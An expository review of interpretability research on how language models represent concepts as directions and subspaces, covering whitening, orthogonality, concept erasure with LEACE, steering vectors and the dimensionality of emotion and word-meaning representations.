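For 171 directions in ten dimensions, q must be at least 161/1,700, so the root-mean-square cosine must be at least about 0.31. If the measured value is lower, no ten-dimensional subspace contains all the directions. This holds for any inner product, because changing the inner product doesn't change the rank.

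### The case for independent directions

Park and colleagues start from the meanings of concepts, calling two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language (English or French) are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since the output cannot switch to both languages at once. They then define a causal inner product as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

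Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts, so they add an assumption. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept should tell us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for example, hardly helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, they derive a family of inner products with d free parameters. They have no principle for choosing among them, so they set every parameter to 1, which gives

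⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance of the model's output vectors across the vocabulary. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening the output vectors.

One advantage of this choice is that multiplying the direction that measures a concept by Σ⁻¹ gives a vector for steering it. A vector made this way replaced "king" with "queen" without affecting capitalisation.

If the theory held exactly, causally separable concepts could not share a low-rank subspace, because orthogonal directions are linearly independent. But the derivation assumes d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the whole space. Full rank is therefore a premise of the theory, so the empirical support has to come from the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most of which were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions include the capitalisation direction, which overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish,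 perhaps because those two languages capitalise similarly, while German capitalises all nouns.

The method also applies to a narrow range of concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that it needs pairs of single tokens that differ in only one concept. No such pair captures truthfulness, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even "king" and "queen" are ambiguous, since they also differ in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead use differences between activations on contrasting prompts, which can be taken at any layer. They still have to choose a geometry, and they try both the original and the whitened coordinates.

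Many concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to these concepts by giving each category a vector. They derive that the step from "animal" to "mammal" (the mammal vector minus the animal vector) should be orthogonal to the animal vector. The vectors for alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile should form the corners of a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. A simplex with k corners takes up k − 1 dimensions, and the dimensions of different simplices add up, so under this theory the rank should keep growing as the hierarchy grows. They report that the theory fits Google's Gemma model on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific.

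### Random directions look orthogonal too

The main objection to this evidence is that the same geometry appears where it shouldn't. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the original code on new lists of words. Joy and sadness are opposites, so words for joy should have negative readings on the sadness direction, but their readings clustered around zero. The paper also tested nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories produced the same orthogonality and simplices, as did an untrained model whose output vectors were random numbers.

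Their explanation is that whitening pushes the vocabulary's vectors as close to mutual orthogonality as the dimensions allow. If there are no more tokens than dimensions, the vectors can become exactly orthogonal, and the result about hierarchies then follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose whitening turns three tokens into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we invent a category that contains all three and represent it by their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The step from the category to the first token is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its inner product with the category vector is zero, even though the category is arbitrary. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions have such small cosines that the difference is hard to see. The simplices are also unsurprising, since a few random points in a high-dimensional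 space almost always form one.

Replacing the animal vector with a random vector r, as a stricter test might, makes the orthogonality disappear, but Lee and colleagues explain why this shows little. The mammal vector is nearly orthogonal to r, so the inner product of (mammal − r) with r is about −‖r‖². This is far from zero for any r of reasonable length, whatever the model has learned about animals.

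I think the objection defeats the claim that near-orthogonality shows how a trained model organises meaning, but it doesn't make the measured angles wrong. If a large set of directions has a very low typical cosine after whitening, the Welch bound still rules out a subspace of very few dimensions that contains them exactly. It doesn't rule out one that nearly contains them, because whitening can spread out directions that almost fit into a few dimensions in the model's own coordinates.

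Near-orthogonality can also arise without whitening. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 that are nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. The paper suggests that training tends to produce large inner products between a concept's vectors in the context and output spaces, and small ones between the vectors of unrelated concepts. It also notes that the conditions for this can fail in practice.

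The exceptions to orthogonality are probably more informative than orthogonality itself. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality in high dimensions, and examine which directions still overlap. They studied all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to follow known relationships between the languages, which random vectors would not do.

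Marinov and colleagues describe the languages as "largely separable", but their 28 directions have the same structure as the example at the start of this section. If they had computed every direction from one word list, the rank would be at most seven by definition, as with the translation directions in LLaMA-2. They kept only words that are single tokens, so their lists differ from pair to pair and the actual rank may be higher.

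*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation of concept hierarchies that doesn't require exact orthogonality. It predicts that in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from how often words appear near each other, the first principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate narrower ones. The paper reports the same pattern in large language models and treats approximate orthogonality as a by-product of word statistics. If this is right, a few dimensions may be enough for a hierarchy's broad distinctions, while the finer ones need many more.

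### When concepts outnumber dimensions

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that some interference between independent concepts is unavoidable. Its example is three concepts that correspond to flipping the sign of the x, y or z coordinate. Each can change without the others, so they are causally separable. But if a model has to represent them in two dimensions, no inner product can make all three orthogonal. In general, if a model represents more than d independent concepts in d dimensions, at least some of them must overlap.

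When there are more concept directions than dimensions, some must overlap, but the overlap can be tiny. By the Welch bound, 100,000 concept directions in 4,096 dimensions must have a root-mean-square cosine of at least about 0.015. Adding more concepts never raises this minimum above 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or about 0.016 here. Larger typical overlaps must have other causes, such as related meanings, a shared subspace or the extraction method. Small overlaps can still add up if many concepts are active at once.

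Gao and colleagues base their hypothesis on the idea that the difference between two states is a weighted sum of overlapping concept directions. For a particular input, they draw an axis from the model's current state to a state that expresses the target concept fluently. Each concept's contribution has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel out. They summarise the perpendicular parts with a plane, taking one dimension from the target concept and the other from the first principal component of the remaining concepts. The axis and plane together form the cylindrical shape that the hypothesis describes.

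A steering vector usually points slightly off the axis, and this error has a size and a direction within the plane. In some sectors of the plane the error helps activate the target concept, and in others it suppresses or delays it. Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of the error but not its sector, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector. They use this to explain why the same steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others, and report consistent evidence from 100 concepts in several models.

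When vectors are added, their components perpendicular to the sum always cancel, so the cancellation is not evidence for the hypothesis. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to (1.6, 0), and the second coordinates cancel. The empirical claim is the one about sectors. The hypothesis requires only that some of the concepts overlap, not that they have low rank.

### A small space that is not a subspace

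Researchers sometimes call a set of representations a small "space" even though it is not a linear subspace. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the J-space, which consists of representations that a model can put into words.

To find it, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream at one layer changes the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a d × d matrix J for each layer. Multiplying the model's output matrix by J gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary, called a J-lens vector. For example, an activation's inner product with the vector for "orange" indicates how strongly that activation pushes the model to output "orange", now or later.

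There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, and the paper notes that they may span all of it. The paper therefore defines the J-space by sparsity, as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary, but it is usually no more than 25, roughly the number of vectors that are meaningfully active at once. Each choice of k vectors gives a k-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

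McCormick's stereo shows why this is not a subspace. If k is 1, the directions for bass, volume and treble give three rays from the origin. The rays span the plane, but most points in the plane are not on any of them. Adding a point on the bass ray to a point on the volume ray gives a point on neither, whereas the sum of two points in a subspace is always in that subspace.

A shared subspace has the same few axes for every input. In the J-space, the part of one activation may combine up to 25 vectors and the part of the next a completely different 25, so there may be no small set of axes that works for all activations. Finding these vectors is also harder than projecting onto a subspace, because there are many ways to write the same activation with an overcomplete set, and the researchers have to search for a sparse one.

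Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the J-space as "not even a linear subspace, but a sparse subframe". A frame is a set of vectors that spans a space, possibly with more members than dimensions, and a subframe is part of one. If a model stores its concepts in superposition, all their directions together form the frame, and the J-lens vectors are the ones that correspond to words. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache also think the J-space holds fewer than 25 separate ideas at once, because several tokens may describe the same thing. They cite later analyses that found about six coherent ideas in total, typically one or two per layer.

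The J-space also accounts for little of the variance of activations, at most 10 per cent at any layer, but it has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then swapped in a different item before it answered. They split each item's concept vector into a part inside the J-space, with a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. When they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

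## Can a single concept need more than one dimension?

A single concept can need more than one dimension, but the usual extraction methods often hide this. Measures of rank and cosine start from one vector per concept, and for a concept with two values, the extraction method can only produce one. Suppose we average the activations for each of a concept's k values and subtract the overall average from each. The resulting k vectors sum to zero when weighted by class size, so the last one follows from the others and together they span at most k − 1 dimensions. That limit is one dimension for two values, two for three values, and six for the seven days of the week. The difference of means between true and false statements would therefore have one dimension in any network.

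This limit applies only to the averages. A two-valued concept may change how widely the activations spread, or shift them in different directions in different contexts. A difference of means discards both effects. A concept with many values may need fewer than k − 1 dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes could read some linguistic concepts from a subspace with fewer dimensions than there were labels.

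### Five estimators

Naowarat and colleagues compare five ways of estimating the subspace of one concept from labelled activations. Two come from classifiers. Multinomial logistic regression trains one weight vector per class and takes the span of those vectors. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions along which the class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class.

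The other three start from averages. Centroid PCA takes the span of the class averages. In this version the averages are not centred, so the subspace can have k dimensions instead of k − 1. The covariance method computes the covariance between each activation coordinate and each label. For two classes, this gives a multiple of the difference of means. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) adds whitening to the covariance method.

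### LEACE step by step

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed to stop every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. In a two-dimensional example with two classes of equal size, the class averages are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) relative to the overall average, so the difference of means is (2, 1). Across all activations, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

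1. Whiten the space. Dividing the first coordinate by 2 gives both coordinates a variance of 1, and the difference of means becomes (1, 1).
2. Find the directions that covary with the labels. With two classes there is only one, (1, 1).
3. Project it out. An activation at (4, 0) is at (2, 0) after whitening. Its part along (1, 1) is (1, 1), and removing that leaves (1, −1).
4. Undo the whitening. Multiplying the first coordinate by 2 gives (2, −1).

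The activation has moved from (4, 0) to (2, −1), parallel to the difference between the class averages. The same steps move both class averages to (0, 0). When the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations. Projecting out (2, 1) without whitening would also make the averages equal, but the mean squared change would be 3.4 instead of 2.5.

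*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal class averages do not remove every trace of a concept, since a linear score may still rank members of one class above members of the other more often than chance. The paper also notes that for a two-valued concept, LEACE removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates. The method therefore fixed the number of dimensions when Guerner and colleagues reported a one-dimensional LEACE subspace for singular and plural verbs, and their empirical finding is how much information that dimension holds. They could also use it to control whether the next verb was singular or plural in two language models, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

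LEACE uses two different vectors. It moves activations along the difference of means, (2, 1), but it uses the weights (0.25, 0.5) to calculate how far to move them. These weights point in the direction LDA would find. Yao and colleagues drew this distinction between a displacement (here, the difference of means) and a rule for reading the concept (here, the weights).

### What is inside and outside the subspace

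Naowarat and colleagues test each subspace in four ways. They train a new probe for the concept on the part of the activations inside the subspace (retention) and another on the part outside (leakage). They then measure how badly a probe for a second concept does inside the subspace (purity) and after they erase the subspace (interference). A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. They use separate data to fit the subspace, train the probes and test them.

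In their first experiment, they ran short biographies through BERT, an older language model. The biographies had labels for two genders and 28 professions. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Estimator | Gender, inside | Gender, outside | Profession, inside | Profession, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 |
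| Centroid PCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 |
| Random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 |

Always guessing the most common label would give 53.5 per cent accuracy for gender and 30.0 per cent for profession. LEACE matches LDA inside the subspace and the covariance method outside it, as expected, because it measures the concept with the LDA vector and changes activations along the covariance vector.

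In the strangest result, from logistic regression, both the subspace and everything outside it appear to contain all the information about gender. Naowarat and colleagues warn that, because of this redundancy, a claim about the structure of one subspace may not hold for another that works equally well.

This does not show that gender has many dimensions. In the LEACE example, projecting out the reading weights (0.25, 0.5) changes the difference of means from (2, 1) to (1.2, −0.6). The class averages still differ, so a new probe can find the concept. Iterative nullspace projection, an older erasure method, repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its weights until no probe works. It would remove two dimensions here, although the averages differ along only one.

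The purity and interference results also depend on the size of the subspace. The LEACE gender and profession subspaces overlap, since a probe on the profession subspace predicts gender with 73 per cent accuracy, and erasing that subspace raises the error on gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent. The overlap hardly shows in tests of the one-dimensional gender subspace. A probe on it predicts professions no better than guessing the most common one, and erasing it raises the error on professions only from 25.3 to 26.5 per cent. This subspace was likely to look pure anyway, because a probe cannot sort people into 28 professions using a single number.

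The second experiment used HuBERT, a speech model, to study phones (speech sounds) and speakers. After LEACE erased the phone subspace, probes on new recordings still identified phones with 29.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 7.8 per cent from always guessing the most common phone. LEACE guarantees complete linear erasure only on the data used to fit it.

Speaker identity was harder to confine to a subspace, because the test speakers were not the ones used to fit it. Even with 1,172 speakers for fitting, a 40-dimensional subspace gave 61 per cent accuracy inside and 40 per cent outside. Using 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions gave 77 per cent inside and 7 per cent outside, but a probe could then also identify phones from the speaker subspace with about 70 per cent accuracy. The k − 1 limit rises with every speaker added, so the number of dimensions for "speaker" means little unless researchers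 also report how many speakers they used and whether the subspace works for other speakers.

### Many probes for one concept

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) treat a concept as a distribution over probe vectors, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace. For each of 16 concepts, including "bird" and "town", they generated 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it. They drew 1,000 of each, trained a probe, and repeated this 1,000 times. They fitted a normal distribution to the resulting weight vectors, using each coordinate's mean and variance and assuming the coordinates vary independently.

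Most of the probes for a concept had cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 with each other. This spread indicates how far a single probe can be trusted, but it arises because the probes were trained on different samples of text. Training each probe on more text would normally bring them closer, without any change in the network. The fitted distribution also has some variance along every coordinate, so it is not a low-dimensional subspace.

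Zhao and colleagues also used the vectors to make Llama-2-7B write joyful film reviews when asked for angry ones. The best result with these vectors averaged 2.98 for joyfulness, while a single probe trained on all the data scored 3.02. The reviews produced using the distribution were slightly more fluent at these settings. However, the vector they added was an average of samples from the distribution, so the experiment compared two single vectors and did not test whether the extra dimensions help.

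### Conceptors and the two poles of a concept

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps some directions in an activation and weakens others. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, stack N activations as the rows of a matrix X, compute R = XᵀX/N, and form

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and α controls how much the conceptor keeps. Along a principal axis of R with mean squared activation s, C multiplies the activation by s/(s + α⁻²). With α = 10, it keeps 99 per cent of the activation along an axis with s = 1, and half along an axis with s = 0.01.

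They used 100 pairs of contrasting sentences each for sentiment, political leaning and depression, then measured how much of the squared length of the difference of means lay in the span of the top ten axes. For sentiment in two Gemma models, axes fitted to both the positive and the negative sentences captured at least 95 per cent, but axes fitted to only one of the two sets captured about 10 per cent. The gap was smaller for political leaning and in a Qwen model.

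This makes sense, because the data varies between positive and negative only when it includes both. A subspace fitted to only positive or only negative examples can therefore miss the direction that separates them. But the result doesn't mean that sentiment has ten dimensions, since one of the ten axes could carry most of the contrast while the rest describe topic, style or sentence length.

The paper also uses the trace of C, the sum of its diagonal entries, as an effective dimension. Averaged over layers, the trace was between 196 and 198 for all three concepts in the smaller Gemma model. With 200 sentences, the trace can't exceed 200, so it mostly reflects the number of sentences. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret the small differences between concepts as differences in complexity, but this seems weak evidence when the trace is so close to its maximum.

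The steering results look better. On 500 new prompts, the conceptor moved the output towards the target sentiment 68 per cent of the time in the smaller Gemma model and 72 per cent in the larger one. A difference vector did so 56 per cent of the time in both models. However, that vector was the average over both poles minus the average of random sentences, rather than the positive average minus the negative average, so the comparison doesn't show that conceptors beat the standard difference of means.

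### Days of the week

Days of the week are a better example of a concept that needs two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gave language models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and applied PCA to the activations at the token for the day. In many layers, the first two components arranged the seven days in a circle. Months showed the same pattern.

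If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a unit circle with Monday at angle zero, the day n days later has coordinates (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)). The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. Neither coordinate is a meaningful scale on its own, but together they represent adding days as rotation. Adding two days rotates every point by two-sevenths of a full turn, and each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones.

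A difference of means between texts with and without a weekday would miss this circle, because averaging over the seven days cancels their positions on it and leaves only a direction towards its centre. The number of dimensions is more informative here than in the two-class examples, because the averages for seven days could have differed along six dimensions, and two of these formed an interpretable pattern. The other four may also distinguish the days.

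Finding a circle doesn't show that a model uses it for arithmetic. GPT-2 also has circular representations of days and months, but its accuracy on both tasks was trivial. Seven points also don't establish that the arcs between them mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this with 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If a model represented uncertainty by moving around the circle, its representation of an even split between Monday and Wednesday would resemble Tuesday. If it mixed the representations of the two days instead, the result would lie on the straight line between them, inside the circle.

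### When is one direction enough?

For a two-valued concept, researchers can look at the difference for each pair of examples before averaging them. Suppose each difference is scaled to length 1 and the average cosine between two differences is A. With many examples, the average cosine between a difference and the mean, which is the steering vector, is then about √A. This is 0.8 if A is 0.64, but only 0.2 if A is 0.04.

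Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviours with Llama-2-7B. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences agreed with each other and when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Different styles of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so even when one direction is enough, others may work too.

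Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful single direction often exists even for concepts that seem hard to steer, but that finding the right layer and strength can take many trials. They studied 20 concepts in three models, using 500 differences per concept from five pairs of prompts and 100 questions. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the most agreement reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score barely changed on average, but it fell noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. A concept can therefore look multidimensional in an experiment that tests only one layer, simply because the experimenter chose the wrong layer.

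They then distinguish two kinds of disagreement between directions. If different prompts give different directions for the same question, the prompts may be inconsistent, and better prompts or filtering can help. If the prompts agree on each question but the direction changes from one question to the next, a single average direction is a compromise between questions. They measure this with granularity, which is the average cosine within questions divided by the average cosine over all pairs. For example, averages of 0.6 within questions and 0.3 overall give a granularity of 2.

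Higher granularity was associated with longer searches and worse steering. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, its correlation with the best score was −0.46. These correlations are moderate, and the reported p-values are smaller than 20 independent concepts would give, which is about 0.04 for a correlation of −0.46. This suggests that the analysis counted repeated runs of the same concept separately. Granularity is still helpful for diagnosing a problem, but researchers can't use it to determine with much confidence whether a particular concept needs another dimension.

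*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong et al., 2026) explains why steering with a difference of means can fail. If the activations with and without a concept form two normal distributions with the same covariance, adding the difference of means turns one into the other with the smallest possible mean squared movement. If the distributions have different shapes or contain several clusters, adding a single vector generally can't turn one into the other. The paper finds such clusters among harmful requests, which researchers contrast with harmless ones to find refusal directions. Its method steers each input with a weighted mixture of shifts between clusters.

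### Concept, noise or mixed data

Suppose that adding a concept shifts activations by (1, 1) in legal texts and by (1, −1) in medical texts, so the shifts span two dimensions. With equal numbers of each kind of text, the difference of means is (1, 0), the part the two shifts share. The second dimension is real and may matter for steering, but it reflects how the concept's effect depends on the subject of the text. If the shifts span only one dimension when researchers analyse each subject separately, the second dimension came from combining the subjects. If they still span more than one, the concept may have more than one part, or the label may cover several concepts.

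Correlations in the data can also make a concept appear to spread beyond its own subspace. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. The verb alone then predicts grammatical number, so removing every dimension that predicts number would also remove the difference between the two verbs. To break the correlation, they combine the number component from one context with the remaining components from another, then measure what each part contributes to the model's predictions.

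Noise is easier to rule out, because dimensions that come from noise change from one half of the data to the other. A dimension count that grows with the number of examples, as the conceptor trace may, isn't a property of the concept. Dimensions that belong to the concept should reappear in new samples and contexts, and changing them should alter the output in a way specific to the concept. For example, moving an activation around the circle for days of the week should change which day the model answers with.

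A matrix with one difference-of-means vector per concept records only the average shift for each concept. Reporting how closely each concept's examples agree would show how much its vector leaves out. Adding a second or third axis for concepts that reliably need one would show whether the concepts still share a low-rank subspace.

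## How many dimensions do word meanings and emotions fill?

Psychologists reduced word meanings to a few dimensions long before language models existed. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as warm to cold, soft to hard and ugly to beautiful. Ratings on different scales were correlated. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. Studies of hundreds of words on dozens of scales repeatedly found that reducing the ratings to three dimensions lost surprisingly little information: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Researchers found the same three dimensions in many countries. Emotion research uses a similar set: valence (how pleasant a feeling is), arousal (how intense or activated it is) and sometimes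 dominance.

### Twenty-eight scales in an embedding matrix

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same structure in language models. They started from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. They dropped 59 words that the models split into several tokens, and 12 scales, some of which were too similar to others (human–machine and natural–artificial, for example). This left 301 words and 28 scales.

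For the model, Kozlowski and colleagues used the embedding matrix, which holds each token's vector as it enters the first layer. These vectors are weights rather than activations, so they don't depend on the surrounding text. For each scale, they chose ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–awful. They took the difference between the two vectors in each pair, normalized it to length 1, and averaged the ten differences. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and the resulting direction.

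In the Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results. Scales that were correlated in the survey were usually also correlated in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the correlation between the two sets of correlations was 0.82.

Kozlowski and colleagues then applied PCA to the table of 301 words and 28 scores. The first three components held between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. If the scores were unrelated, chance correlations in a sample of 301 words would give the top three components only about 17 per cent, so the scores clearly overlap. However, about half of their variance lies outside the three components, and the human ratings were more concentrated than the models' scores.

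The first component was evaluation in every Gemma model, and the bad–good scale contributed most to it. The second was what Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", rather than potency. Its main scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and it ran from words like "plain" and "base" to words like "spicy" and "fiery". The third was roughly activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other. This last match may be slightly overstated, because "calm" and "slow" are also poles of two of the component's main scales, and a word that helps define a direction will get an extreme score on it.

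### Three dimensions of scores, not of directions

Because the PCA used the words' scores, the three components describe how these 301 words vary. As with size and weight, that doesn't show that the directions themselves lie in a three-dimensional space.

Kozlowski and colleagues recognised that the correlations might reflect the choice of words, so they also computed the cosines between the directions. Many were below 0.05 and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. These values are much too small for the directions to lie in a three-dimensional subspace, because the Welch bound requires 28 directions in three dimensions to have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.56. If the actual root-mean-square cosine were 0.2, which is probably an overestimate, the participation ratio of the directions would be about 13, and the best three axes would capture at most 43 per cent of their squared length.

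Small cosines can still be meaningful. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between the same two scales in the survey, so the directions overlap in much the same pattern as human judgements. This pattern would not appear if the directions were as close to orthogonal as possible or overlapped at random. Kozlowski and colleagues also report that moving a word along one scale changed the model's judgements of it on overlapping scales.

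The true overlap between scales may be larger than the measured cosines, because ten antonym pairs give a noisy direction. Suppose two antonym differences from the same scale have an average cosine of 0.1. Then only about 53 per cent of the squared length of the ten-pair average comes from what the pairs share, and the rest is specific to the words chosen. Two scales with a true cosine of 0.4 would then have a measured cosine of about 0.21. Comparing directions from two halves of each list of pairs would show how large this effect is. Until someone does that, the results support a few strong shared axes plus a lot of variation specific to individual scales, though an unknown part of that variation is noise.

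### Does whitening remove noise or meaning?

Park and colleagues used whitening to make separable concepts orthogonal. Kozlowski and colleagues suspected that this would distort concepts whose meanings are related, so they repeated their comparison with human ratings after whitening the embeddings. The average correlation fell by about 20 per cent. They explain the drop by arguing that people draw on shared associations when they rate words, so reducing the overlap between the scales discards information that the ratings contain.

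This is a good argument against treating whitened coordinates as the natural ones for studying meaning. But whitening also magnifies noise, and directions estimated from ten pairs are likely to be noisy. This noise alone could lower the correlation, even if the overlap between scales had no meaning. If noise is the cause, the loss in correlation should shrink as researchers add antonym pairs, whereas it should remain if shared meaning is the cause.

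The result also doesn't show that whitening is bad for steering. Park and colleagues wanted a vector that changes one concept without changing others, and a vector can do that well even if it predicts less accurately how people associate words.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Word embeddings describe single words out of context. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read whole stories. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", and had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, about 205,000 in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and physical sensations.

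They extracted the vectors in three steps:

1. Run each story through the model and average the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average over the stories for each emotion, and subtract the mean across all the emotions.
3. Run emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, find the principal components that explain half the variance of those activations, and project them out of the emotion vectors.

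The second step centres the vectors. This removes anything that all 171 emotions share, such as a general difference between emotional and neutral text, and limits the vectors' rank to 170. The third step is meant to remove variation unrelated to emotion. It could also remove a dimension along which emotions and neutral text both vary, but Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without this step.

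At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, the first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and the second for 15 per cent. Together they accounted for 41 per cent, whereas two of 170 equal components would account for just over 1 per cent. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret these components as valence and arousal. At other layers, arousal is spread over the second and third components.

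These two numbers also limit the participation ratio to between about 6 and 11. It is about 11 if the remaining 59 per cent of the variance is spread evenly over 168 components, and about 6 if it is packed into a few components that each hold no more than 15 per cent. Both values are low for 171 vectors, but several times larger than two. The list also includes many near-synonyms, such as "angry", "enraged", "furious", "irate" and "mad", which would lower the ratio in any model that represents synonyms similarly.

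Some of the variance outside the first two components appears meaningful. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters, anger, hostility and frustration formed one group, and fear and anxiety were together in another. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so valence and arousal don't separate them well. Some psychologists add dominance as a third dimension partly for this reason, since an angry person typically feels more in control than a frightened one.

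### Is arousal as clear as valence?

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and a replication in open models allow a comparison of valence and arousal in other networks. Sun, Yan and colleagues used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they computed the difference between the mean activations for comments with that label and for neutral comments in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and looked for directions that matched the ratings.

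In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) replicated Anthropic's method with the same 171 emotions but only nine stories per emotion. They tested two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each on stories written by Apertus and on stories written by Gemma.

The table shows how strongly single principal components correlate with valence and arousal ratings. The ratings came from people, except in the Llama row, where they came from the model. The values are peaks across layers, except for Claude, where they come from one chosen layer.

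| Study | Model | Text | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's stories | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Reddit comments | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus's stories | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma's stories | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus's stories | 0.79 | 0.20 |
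| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma's stories | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence is clear in every row, and arousal is always weaker. The values near 0.2 are very weak evidence because, although a correlation of 0.15 is significant at the 5 per cent level with 171 emotions, each value is the best of 31 or 40 layers.

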